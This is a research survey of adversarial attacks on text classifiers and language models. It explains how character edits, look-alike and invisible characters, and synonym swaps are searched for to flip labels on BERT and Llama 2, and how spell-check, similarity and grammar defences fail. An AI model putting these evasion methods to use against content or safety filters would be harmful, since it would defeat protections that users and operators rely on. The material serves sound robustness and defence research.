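In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) found that splitting misspelled words into fragments left a classifier more vulnerable than treating them as blanks. They used SST, a collection of single sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and let an attacker try every permitted one-character edit until the label changed. The accuracy of a word-level recurrent network fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, while BERT's fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, which is worse than guessing.

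Their explanation is that BERT gives the attacker more distinct inputs to choose from. The word-level network receives the same input for every misspelling of "beautiful" outside its dictionary, so if one fails to change the label, the rest will too. Almost every misspelling reaches BERT as a different string of pieces, so the attacker can try them all and keep the most damaging. Word-substitution attacks benefit in the same way from having 50 candidates for each word.

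A misspelling can also make one word resemble another. Ebrahimi and colleagues studied a classifier that builds each word's embedding from its characters. When they changed "local" to "loral", the words with the nearest embeddings were "moral" and "coral". Similarly, "pas!t" was closer to "pasture" and "pastor" than to "past".

### Finding the letter to change

Ebrahimi and colleagues' HotFlip attack applies the gradient estimate described earlier to single letters. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols allows nearly 14,000 different flips, and the estimate ranks them all at once. HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of flips, since each later letter in the word moves one place to the right. It treats a deletion similarly, with the later letters moving to the left. Longer series would otherwise add up to larger estimates, so HotFlip divides the total by $\sqrt{2N}$, where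 *N* is the number of flips. To combine several edits, it keeps the ten most promising partial solutions at each step.

Replacing one character was sometimes enough to fool a character-level classifier trained on AG News. The classifier labeled a story about a township's anniversary, celebrated "in a mood of optimism", as "World" with 57% confidence. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", it labeled the story "Science/Technology" with 95% confidence. HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. When they required only 50% confidence, HotFlip changed 4.2% of the characters on average.

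DeepWordBug, the attack by Gao and colleagues, needs only the classifier's probabilities, whereas HotFlip needs its parameters. One of DeepWordBug's scoring methods replaces each word with the "unknown" symbol and measures the fall in probability, much as TextFooler does by deleting words. Another, suited to networks that read in order, compares the output for the first *i* words with the output for the first *i* − 1, does the same from the other end of the text, and adds the two differences. The attack then makes a random edit in each of the highest-scoring words without checking which edit works best.

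DeepWordBug cut the accuracy of a word-level network on AG News from 90.5% to 24.8% with up to 30 edits per text. An AG News item has about 41 words, so 30 edits can alter most of them. Emails from the company Enron, labelled as spam or legitimate, are a harder test because they average 190 words, and 30 edits affect only about 16% of the words. Accuracy on these emails still fell from 96.4% to 25.8% with the best of the scores.

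*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack that mixes misspelling with word substitution. For each important word, the attack tries five changes: inserting a space ("awf ul"), deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a look-alike or one from a neighbouring key ("fo0lish"), and replacing the word with a near neighbour from an embedding space. It keeps the change that most lowers the classifier's confidence. In long texts, it saves queries by submitting each sentence separately and starting with the ones that most support the current label. It succeeded on every IMDB review that Li and colleagues tried against Amazon's commercial sentiment service.

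### Charmer and newer models

DeepWordBug and TextBugger choose a word before choosing an edit, so they may miss the most damaging character in the text. Charmer, introduced in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024), searches by position instead. It can edit at any character, at any gap between characters, or at either end, which gives 201 places in a text of 100 characters. The attack puts a space in each place and records the effect on the classifier. At each of the 20 most sensitive places, it tries every character of the alphabet and a deletion, then adopts the most damaging result. It ranks the places again after the first edit, which may have changed which ones matter, and continues for up to 10 edits, or 20 on AG News.

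The table compares Charmer with three older attacks in the same experiments. The edit figures are the average number of characters changed in a successful attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using a faster version of Charmer that tries only one place per step.

| Attack | Success on BERT, AG News | Edits | Success on BERT, SST | Edits | Success on Llama 2, SST |
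|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 81.4% | 3.7 | 50.8% |
| TextBugger | 50.9% | 19.8 | 68.5% | 6.0 | 41.9% |
| TextFooler | 79.0% | 53.2 | 95.2% | 17.2 | 85.8% |
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 100% | 1.5 | 95.5% |

The older character-level attacks were much less effective on Llama 2, but Charmer lost hardly any of its effectiveness. Abad Rocamora and colleagues claim a success rate above 95% in every benchmark, but their own results on Llama 2 and Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model, range from 89% to 98%. Both models date from 2023, so these rates may not hold for the far larger models that followed. TextFooler was also tested on both Llama 2 and BERT, which allows a direct comparison that the experiments with surrogates and small query budgets could not provide. It changed 86% of Llama 2's correct labels on SST, compared with 95% of BERT's.

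Charmer's altered texts seldom fool a classifier other than the one they were made for. The highest success rate between any two models was 55%, on a task that uses pairs of sentences, and on AG News it was below 10%. DeepWordBug's texts fooled other models much more often, cutting the accuracy of other word-level networks from about 90% to between 20% and 50%. Presumably those networks all share one weakness, the "unknown" embedding, whereas Charmer exploits quirks in how one network handles certain pieces.

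### The trace in the text

Most misspelt texts are unnatural but valid, since readers still label them correctly. Pruthi and colleagues checked 50 reviews that had fooled a classifier and found that 48 kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. In a larger test by Ebrahimi and colleagues, people's median accuracy in naming a story's topic fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. Hauser and colleagues estimated that at most about 4% of successful word substitutions preserved the meaning throughout, which is a far lower rate, although preserving the meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving the label.

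The altered words are easy to find. HotFlip accepts an edit only if the result is not a word in its vocabulary, because a new word would be more likely to change the meaning. Each edit therefore leaves a non-word that a dictionary check can catch. Charmer has no such rule, but its most common edits insert punctuation, as in "for$ce".

An attacker can avoid non-words by making edits that produce other real words, but this changes the meaning. One attack in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' collection turned "bleak" into "beak". According to *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), changing a single character can turn one word into another and make an image generator draw a different object. In that case, the generator has correctly followed the altered prompt.

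*Modeling the Attack* (2025) lists look-alike and invisible characters among the edits that people often miss but that disrupt tokenisation. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in most fonts but has a different code. A zero-width space is invisible but can still split a word in two. A program can detect either character, and few ordinary texts mix two alphabets within a word. BERT has no token for some rare characters, and 48% of the AG News texts that TextBugger altered contained at least one symbol that BERT could only treat as unknown.

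Misspellings also raise perplexity. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three sentences with the perplexity that GPT-2 assigns to each:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 |

The second sentence reverses the meaning of the first, but its perplexity is less than twice as high. The third keeps the meaning of the first, but its perplexity is nearly eight times as high. Perplexity measures how surprising the wording is, so it is not evidence of whether an altered text has kept its meaning.

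The typo stands out so strongly partly because the sentence has only four words, and perplexity averages surprise over the whole text. The same extra surprise in a 40-word news item would raise perplexity by less than a quarter. Charmer's altered AG News texts had an average perplexity of 161, compared with 334 for TextFooler's, because Charmer changed about four characters and TextFooler changed many whole words. A score for the whole text can therefore miss a non-word that a dictionary lookup would catch. This limit also matters when detectors use perplexity against word substitutions.

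### Repairing the text before classification

A program can detect the damage, so a defender can try to undo it before the text reaches the classifier. The simplest repair, Unicode normalisation, converts variants of a character, such as the full-width letters used in East Asian typesetting, to one standard form. It does not turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one, because they are different letters, so a filter also needs a table of look-alikes. Removing invisible characters takes a separate rule. If the filter covers the substitution, these steps can restore the original text exactly. However, the filter should keep Cyrillic letters in Russian text and invisible characters in the several scripts that use them legitimately.

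Correcting an ordinary misspelling requires guessing the intended word, and Pruthi and colleagues trained a separate network to do this. The network receives each word as its first letter, its last letter, and an unordered count of the letters between them. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" are identical in this form, so swapping inner letters has no effect. The network also uses the surrounding words, and the word it predicts as most likely then goes to the classifier.

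This recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling words outside it: leaving them unchanged, passing them to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,000 words, and replacing them with a neutral word such as "a". They compared the results with After the Deadline, the best free spell-checker they found, and with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from altered texts. The table shows BERT's accuracy on SST when the attacker can use any type of edit.

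| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spell-checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser with second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser with neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The neutral word gave the best protection, although the version with two recognisers identified words better, getting 6.9% of them wrong instead of 10.6%. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. Take the *n* possible misspellings $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ of a sentence, run each through the recogniser *W*, and count how many different inputs reach the classifier:

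$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of distinct inputs from } W(s'_1), \dots, W(s'_n)}{n}\right]$$

If 100 misspellings lead to 15 different inputs to the classifier, the sensitivity is 15%, and the attacker has 15 chances to find an input that changes the label. For BERT, sensitivity was 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. A wrong guess does little harm if it is always the same word and that word doesn't affect the label.

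This may also explain why the spell-checker helped BERT but lowered the accuracy under attack of two of the four classifiers tested. For a network that used both words and characters, accuracy after one edit was 56.6% without the spell-checker and 48.5% with it. A spell-checker can turn different misspellings into different real words, and some of those words may mislead a classifier more than the misspellings do.

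When BERT had to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, the neutral word kept its accuracy at 82.5% after two edits, compared with 31% without the defence. But accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89% to 84%, because the recogniser also replaced correctly spelt names that it did not know.

### Do spell-checkers make these attacks harmless?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that many researchers lost interest in character-level attacks because defences of this kind seemed strong enough. The tests that gave this impression limited the attacker's edits. Pruthi and colleagues allowed edits only between the first and last letters of words with at least four letters, reasoning that people read such text easily. In 2020, Jones and colleagues proposed a defence that gives similar-looking words a shared code, and tested it under comparable limits.

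Charmer does not need these limits to keep a review's sentiment readable, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed them one at a time. The table shows Charmer's success rate on SST against BERT with each defence.

| Limits on the attacker | Word recognition | Shared codes |
|---|---|---|
| All five in force | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Any character allowed, not only lower-case letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| First letter may change | 98.6% | 88.9% |
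| Last letter may change | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Short words may change | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| The same word may change twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| No limits | 100% | 100% |

The first-letter and last-letter results fit the design of the recogniser, which relies on those letters. Allowing any character matters most because it lets an attack use a space. One attack changed "charming" to "ch rming", which the recogniser treated as two words and turned into "cold running". Another changed "astounding" to "antounding", which the recogniser turned into "annoying". When the recogniser replaces praise with a complaint, it causes the error, and a classifier that outputs "negative" has correctly labelled the text it received.

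Even the restricted attack succeeded 70% of the time against the word-recognition defence, leaving an accuracy of about 26%. Pruthi and colleagues measured 68% after two edits; accuracy fell further here because Charmer could make up to ten. The unrestricted attack needed an average of 1.3 edits to defeat BERT with the recogniser in place and 1.5 to defeat BERT alone. Spell-checkers therefore do not make character-level attacks harmless in general, but they help against an attacker who makes only one or two edits that resemble ordinary typing mistakes.

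Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising, although it performed poorly in 2019. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes two forms of it. One builds the attack into the loss of a particular model, and the other trains a general-purpose model on altered texts. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues generated Charmer's edits during training, Charmer's success rate with a single edit fell from 64% to 20%. BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews also fell, from 92.4% to 87.2%, and the training did not reduce the success rate of TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms and still succeeded 95% of the time.

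Almost all of this evidence comes from English. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most of these attacks were designed for alphabetic languages and that too little research has examined how well they apply to Japanese. Japanese has several writing systems and no spaces between words, so mixed scripts and strings missing from the dictionary are less clear signs of an attack than they are in English.

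At least in English, it is easier to detect damage to a text than to repair it. The recogniser could not recover "charming" from "ch rming", but a dictionary lookup would have shown that "rming" is not a word. A defender could send such texts to a person instead of guessing, but there might be many to review because honest writers misspell words too.

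## Measurements of the substituted words: rarity, wrong sense and bad grammar

One film-review sentence reads "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". PWWS, the attack that takes its candidates from WordNet, changed it to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which switched the victim classifier's label from positive to negative. Both new words are rare and match the wrong sense of the word they replace. "Impertinent" fits "smart" in the sense of cheeky, and "odoriferous" fits "sweet" as a description of a smell. "Impertinent" also introduces a grammatical error, because the article before it should now be "an".

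A program can count rare words, words used in the wrong sense and grammatical errors in thousands of altered texts without human readers. The counts also help locate the cause, which may be the list of candidate substitutes, the constraints meant to filter that list, or the search for a word that changes the classifier's label.

### How much rarer the new words are

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues give the romantic-comedy example in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020). They attacked three film-review classifiers, using 2,000 IMDB reviews and the 1,821 test sentences of SST. The classifiers were RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and two smaller networks, one convolutional and one recurrent. For each replaced word and its replacement, they took the natural logarithm of the number of times the word occurs in the classifier's training data.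 A difference of 1 on this scale means a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

They ran PWWS, the genetic attack and two simple baselines that replace randomly chosen words with WordNet synonyms. One baseline picks the synonym at random, and the other picks the synonym that most changes the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The table gives the mean log frequencies for attacks on RoBERTa, which labelled 93.4% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly.

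| Attack | Original word, IMDB | Replacement, IMDB | Original word, SST | Replacement, SST | Accuracy under attack, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonym | 7.6 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 87.3% |
| Most damaging synonym | 7.6 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 41.5% |
| Genetic attack | 6.5 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 41.0% |

For PWWS on IMDB, the difference is 2.5. Since $e^{2.5}$ is about 12, a typical replacement occurred about a twelfth as often as the word it replaced, roughly 80 times compared with 990. For the genetic attack, the factor is about 16.

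Some replacements never occurred in the training data. Excluding them lowers the factor for PWWS from 12 to 7 on IMDB and from 7 to 2 on SST, so much of the rarity on SST comes from words absent from the classifier's labelled training examples. SST consists of single sentences, so it contains less text and is more likely to lack an unusual synonym.

Hauser and colleagues, whose AG News counts showed the same pattern, also counted how often the original and substituted words occurred in the Yelp training data. The median fell from 4,240 occurrences to 19 for TextFooler, from 5,715 to 13 for PWWS and from 4,601 to 44 for BAE. For BERT-Attack it fell only from 4,521 to 3,398.

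### Where the rarity comes from

The random synonyms show the largest gap in the table, a factor of about 67 on IMDB. That attack does not use the classifier, and it only lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 93.4% to 87.3%. Replacing words with WordNet synonyms therefore makes the wording rarer whether or not the synonyms are chosen to change a label. A word that occurs 2,000 times in the training data has few synonyms that are as common.

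Part of the gap arises because the random attack replaced more common words. These typically had about 2,000 occurrences, compared with about 990 for the words PWWS replaced. But the random attack's replacements were also rarer, with about 30 occurrences compared with 80 for PWWS.

The two baselines allow a cleaner comparison because both replace random words with synonyms from the same lists and differ only in how they choose the synonym. Against RoBERTa, choosing the most damaging synonym cut accuracy to 41.5%, yet the replacements were no rarer than random ones (mean log frequency 3.6, compared with 3.4). Against the recurrent network, the most damaging synonyms were about half as common as random ones (2.8 compared with 3.5). The convolutional network was in between, at 3.3. Presumably RoBERTa's general training had already covered most words that were rare in the reviews.

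On this evidence, the synonym source accounts for most of the rarity in attacks on a pretrained classifier. Strict constraints may also make the substituted words rarer. Hauser and colleagues found that BAE's replacements on AG News appeared a median of 4 times in the training data, compared with 344 for BERT-Attack, which also draws on BERT but has a much looser sentence threshold. However, BAE seldom succeeded on AG News, so its figure comes from a small, selected group of texts.

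In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as frequent as the words they replaced, and the attacks became much weaker. They attribute this to the smaller number of candidates. To find out whether common substitutes are also individually less effective than rare ones, they would have had to compare this attack with one that had equally few candidates but included rare words.

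### Rare pairs of words

A common word can still be out of place. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, therefore counted sequences of words as well as single ones. A text *x* of *L* words contains $m = L - n + 1$ overlapping sequences of *n* words. If $c_1, \dots, c_m$ are the numbers of times these sequences occur in the training data, the frequency of the text is their average:

$$\Phi_n(x) = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m}{m}$$

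They ran six attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and the genetic attack, against three classifiers on IMDB and AG News, and compared $\Phi_n$ before and after.

| Length of sequence | Frequency fell | Unchanged | Frequency rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 2 words | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 3 words | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 words | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

Counting word pairs caught the most cases. In one example, an attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning" in a sentence about a film, so that it said children "will be stunning by this tired retread". "Stunning" is more common than "impressed" in the training data, with 22 occurrences compared with 6. But neither "be stunning" nor "stunning by" occurs there, while "be impressed" and "impressed by" both do. Counting pairs therefore detects some grammatical errors that counting single words misses. The measure stops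 being useful for longer sequences, because most four-word sequences are absent from the training data both before and after the substitution.

The formula behind these percentages averages raw counts, so one replacement of a very common word can outweigh many others. If an attack replaces a word that has 700 occurrences with one that has 20, the total falls by 680. Ten further swaps that each add 50 occurrences would restore only 500, and the text would still count as rarer. The percentages also lack a baseline. Mozes and colleagues' results suggest that replacing words with random synonyms would lower the average word frequency of most texts too.

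Lu and colleagues used random swaps to make two versions of each IMDB test review, one with rarer words and one with more common words. They did not search for swaps that changed the classifier's label. A convolutional network was about as confident of the correct label on the versions with more common words as on the originals, but less confident on the versions with rarer words. Rare words can therefore lower a classifier's confidence in the correct label even when they were not chosen to fool it.

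They then trained classifiers on altered reviews, choosing the alterations only for their low frequency. On IMDB, accuracy under attack, averaged over three attacks and three classifiers, rose from 10.7% to 69.3% when they used pairs. The usual method, which uses the classifier's gradients to find the most harmful changes, did about as well, at 68.2%.

### Substitutions that people chose

If changing a classifier's label required rare words, people who attack it by hand would need them too. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) examines 170 IMDB reviews that 43 crowdworkers altered word by word to try to fool RoBERTa. It compares them with versions of the same reviews altered by four automated attacks. The analysis includes both successful and failed attempts, but only those where other crowdworkers judged that the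 altered review had kept its sentiment.

| Who or what chose the words | Mean fall in log frequency | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Genetic attack | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| BAE | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| SememePSO | 2.4 | 11 |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 12 |

SememePSO takes its candidate words from a dictionary that breaks word meanings into basic units. The genetic attack's fall is smaller here than in the 2020 study (1.5 compared with 2.8), perhaps because this comparison left out reviews whose sentiment had changed. The figures are therefore best compared within each study.

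Rare words are not strictly necessary to change the label, since people sometimes changed it with words nearly as common as the originals. Within each method, the replacements in successful attempts were also no rarer than those in failed ones. For TextFooler, the fall in frequency was 2.5 in both cases. This agrees with the comparison of the two baselines on RoBERTa, where choosing words for the damage they did to the classifier did not make them rarer.

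In the counter-fitted embedding space, the replacements people chose were further from the original words when the attempt succeeded (mean cosine distance 0.52) than when it failed (0.44). Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a higher number means less similar words. The genetic attack showed no such difference, and the difference for BAE was tiny. A writer who avoids rare words may have to move further from the original meaning to change the label, although 170 reviews from a single dataset are weak evidence for that.

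The automated attacks also tended to remove words that express an opinion. About 20% of the words TextFooler replaced appear in a standard list of words with positive or negative sentiment, compared with 14% of the words it inserted. For BAE the share dropped from 17% to 4%, while for people it hardly changed (23% to 21%). Rare words are less likely to be on such a list, so these figures may exaggerate how much opinion the automated attacks removed.

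### Synonyms of the wrong sense

A rare synonym can still be correct, as when "galling" replaces "annoying". Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined whether the replacements were synonyms in the sentences where they appeared. One example is a film review that says "I highly recommend it". In WordNet, one sense of "recommend" is to express a good opinion of something, and its synonyms include "commend". Another is to push for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, and its synonyms include "urge" and "advocate". PWWS merges these sets of synonyms, so it treats "I highly urge it" and "I highly commend it" as equally good replacements.

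To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee took 4,140 adversarial examples from a public collection by Yoo and colleagues. PWWS had made these examples from AG News stories to fool BERT. A program predicted the sense of each original word from its sentence. They then checked whether the replacement was a synonym for that sense, a synonym for another sense, or another form of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend".

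Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% matched the word's sense in the sentence, 75.4% came from another sense and 3.8% were word forms. An appendix gives slightly different figures for the same replacements: 16.2% matched, 73.2% came from another sense, 3.9% were word forms and 6.7% fit none of these groups. The average text contained six replacements. If each had an independent 20% chance of matching, all six would match in only about one text in 15,000.

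A substitute that matches the wrong sense of a word is often ungrammatical too. PWWS changed the headline "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". Each new word is a synonym of the old one only when the old one is used as a different part of speech. "Profits" matches "wins" as a noun, "yield" matches "grant" as a verb, and "bailiwick" matches "study" as a noun meaning a field of knowledge. PWWS doesn't require a substitute to be the same part of speech as the original, so it accepted all three.

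Other swaps leave the grammar intact. In a story about a poisoned Ukrainian politician, PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage", so that a scientist "analyzed his lineage", a phrase that would suit a different story. The text is still world news, so its correct label has not changed. Chiang and Lee call such swaps invalid because they alter the meaning, so their 75% is not an estimate of how often people would label the altered text differently.

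WordNet is also a strict standard, separating senses so finely that a synonym from the "wrong" set may not change the sentence's meaning. "I highly advocate it" would count as a mismatch, although a reader would still take it as praise. But the standard can be too lenient, because "I highly commend it" has the right sense and still sounds stiff. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that a matching synonym may not fit the words around it.

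Guessing senses automatically adds another source of error. Programs that do this often make mistakes when senses are close, and for a word with many senses, a wrong guess can easily make a correct swap look like a mismatch. This probably inflates the 75% but is unlikely to explain all of it, because if every swap were correct, the program would have to be wrong about three-quarters of the time to produce that figure.

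### What a candidate set contains

Attacks that don't use WordNet have fewer synonyms to choose from. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News stories and generated 30 candidates for each one from each of three sources: the counter-fitted embedding space, BERT with the original word hidden, and BERT with the original word left in. The first three rows of the table show what an average set of 30 contained. The last row gives the same breakdown for the 49,510 replacements that TextFooler made on AG News, scaled to 30.

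| Source | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Word forms | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |
| TextFooler's replacements, per 30 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.50 | 27.27 |

An attack that uses embedding neighbours finds a synonym with the right sense for roughly one word in five. An attack that masks the word and uses BERT to predict replacements finds one for about one word in twelve. The other candidates are not synonyms in the right sense, and the attack relies on its constraints to reject the bad ones.

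TextFooler's replacements have almost the same composition as the set of embedding neighbours. Neither the share of real synonyms nor the share of wrong senses rises visibly between the first row and the last. The first should have risen if TextFooler's constraints favoured real synonyms, and the second if its search for a label change favoured wrong senses. At least by this classification, the candidate set determines how good the replacements are, and the later steps do not correct its faults.

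The classification is coarse, because 91% of the replacements fall under "other words", which vary a great deal. For "private" in a story about a private space flight, the embedding neighbours included "personal", "camera" and "soldier". For "team", BERT's suggestions included "crew" and "group" when the word was left unmasked. WordNet lists neither as a synonym of "team", but either would do little harm in a story about a team of rocketeers. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the other words, so the table can't show how many were acceptable. The constraints may also have removed some of the worst ones without changing the totals.

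The altered story suggests that many bad substitutes passed TextFooler's checks. TextFooler changed "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date" to "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline", and "manned rocket" to "desolate bomb". "Remit" was among the embedding neighbours of "team", and "privy" among those of "private".

### Why word similarity doesn't catch them

TextFooler rejects a candidate if its embedding is too far from the original word's. This check helps only if correct replacements tend to be closer than incorrect ones. Chiang and Lee tested this by mixing right-sense synonyms with one other kind of word at a time and accepting every word above a similarity threshold. At each threshold, precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms accepted. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) combines the results for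 all thresholds. A perfect test scores 1, and Chiang and Lee put guessing at 0.5.

| Right-sense synonyms mixed with | AUPR |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms of another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The embedding-distance test is good at rejecting antonyms, which counter-fitting pushes apart, and random words. It is little better than guessing at telling one sense of a word from another, because each word has a single position in the embedding space. The distance from "recommend" to "urge", for example, is the same in a film review as in travel advice.

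The score for word forms is below 0.5, which means that a form such as "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a real synonym is. A stricter threshold therefore discards synonyms first and keeps word forms, most of which are ungrammatical in place of the original. For example, TF-Adj, the TextFooler variant with stricter constraints that Morris and colleagues proposed, changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

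### Why sentence similarity doesn't catch them

A sentence encoder could in principle detect that "urge" doesn't fit, because it also processes the surrounding words. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in AG News stories, using a single kind of replacement each time, and used the Universal Sentence Encoder to measure how similar the altered text was to the original. Like TextFooler, they compared only the 15 words around the latest change.

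Similarity fell slowly as Chiang and Lee replaced more words. Even with random common words it stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher, and many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Word forms scored highest. Right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms scored equally high, and antonyms scored almost the same. The ranges for the different kinds of replacement overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. Scores were even higher when they compared whole sentences instead of 15-word windows, because more of the words were the same.

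They attribute this to training. Most sentence encoders do not learn from pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, which is the kind of pair an attack produces. A newer encoder with 420 million parameters was no better. Two smaller ones, trained on human ratings of sentence similarity, separated antonyms from synonyms more clearly, but at least one of them still failed to separate the right sense of a word from the wrong one.

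Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, rated the same encoder more favourably. He attacked the similarity models directly, replacing words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score high. An altered text that passes the constraint reveals a flaw in the constraint, not in the victim classifier. Morris found that such texts are typically less common than ordinary adversarial examples. He judged the Universal Sentence Encoder effective as a constraint, and BERTScore, a similarity measure built on BERT, nearly useless.

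Chiang and Lee's result is more relevant to TextFooler because they changed only words that TextFooler had replaced, while Morris's attack could change others. Similarity scores still have some value, since Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a replacement when its word or sentence similarity was higher. Their sample came from four attacks and included many words barely related to the originals. The scores seem able to separate related words from unrelated ones, but they are much less useful once an attack has limited itself to near neighbours.

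### Why a grammar checker doesn't catch them

TF-Adj also rejects any text in which LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, finds a new error. Chiang and Lee tested the checker on 1,039 AG News texts in which it had found no errors. They corrupted verbs by fixed rules, such as turning past-tense verbs into "-ing" forms, which changed "Michael Phelps won the gold medal" to "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal". They corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors. It reported no errors in "IBM to hires even more new workers".

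That is about one reported error for every four or five corrupted verbs. The true detection rate could be somewhat different, since one error message may cover two verbs, and headlines leave out so many words that it is sometimes hard to say a changed verb is wrong. The average also doesn't show how many texts passed without any error message. But an attack changes one word at a time and tries another candidate when the checker reports an error, so a checker that misses most bad verb forms leaves many candidates the attack can use.

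TF-Adj often changes the form of a word because other forms of the same word score highest on the word and sentence similarity tests, and the grammar checker misses many of the errors they cause. BAE, whose sentence threshold is also fairly strict, tends to choose such forms too. They made up 7.7% of its replacements on AG News, compared with 2% to 4% of the candidates that BERT proposed in Chiang and Lee's test.

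### Other classifiers, other languages and better synonyms

Most of the evidence on wrong senses comes from BERT and AG News, but the result also holds for other classifiers. Chiang and Lee found that between 70% and 75% of PWWS's substitutions against a convolutional network, a recurrent network and RoBERTa used the wrong sense of the original word. Correct synonyms were also scarce in altered texts from SST and IMDB.

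All these measurements concern English. Chiang and Lee are unsure whether attacks in other languages share the faults, but they expect poor results from any attack that uses the same kinds of candidates and constraints. Grammar could be a bigger problem in languages such as Spanish or German, where replacing a noun with a synonym of another gender can make the surrounding article and adjectives wrong, much as substituting "impertinent" made the "a" before it wrong.

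If the candidate sets cause most of the bad substitutions, better synonyms should reduce them. Chiang and Lee's first recommendation is to identify a word's sense before looking it up in WordNet. Karlberger and colleagues' attack on spam filters did this in the 2000s and still produced "weight passing results", so the sense has to be identified accurately. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that generates the altered texts with a large language model. Both people and GPT-4 rated these texts well above those from older attacks.

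## Human judgements of meaning, grammar and naturalness

Counts of rare words and wrong senses don't show whether readers notice the changes or still understand the text. Most teams that published an attack asked people about this, but they asked very few. Dyrmishi and colleagues list 2 raters for the TextFooler paper, 3 each for the BAE and BERT-Attack papers, 6 for the PWWS paper and 20 for the genetic-attack paper. From 2020, other researchers ran larger studies that compared several attacks, and their raters judged the altered texts much more harshly.

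### Does the altered text mean the same?

Morris and colleagues collected IMDB, Yelp and MR reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, and IMDB reviews that the genetic attack had altered to fool a recurrent network. They sampled 100 adversarial examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each example. The workers saw the original next to the altered text, with the differences highlighted, and rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

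Morris and colleagues set the pass mark at an average of 4, or "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one text, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". On average, only about five of the ten raters for each text chose the most popular answer. The score for a single text is therefore rough, but each attack's average comes from at least a thousand ratings.

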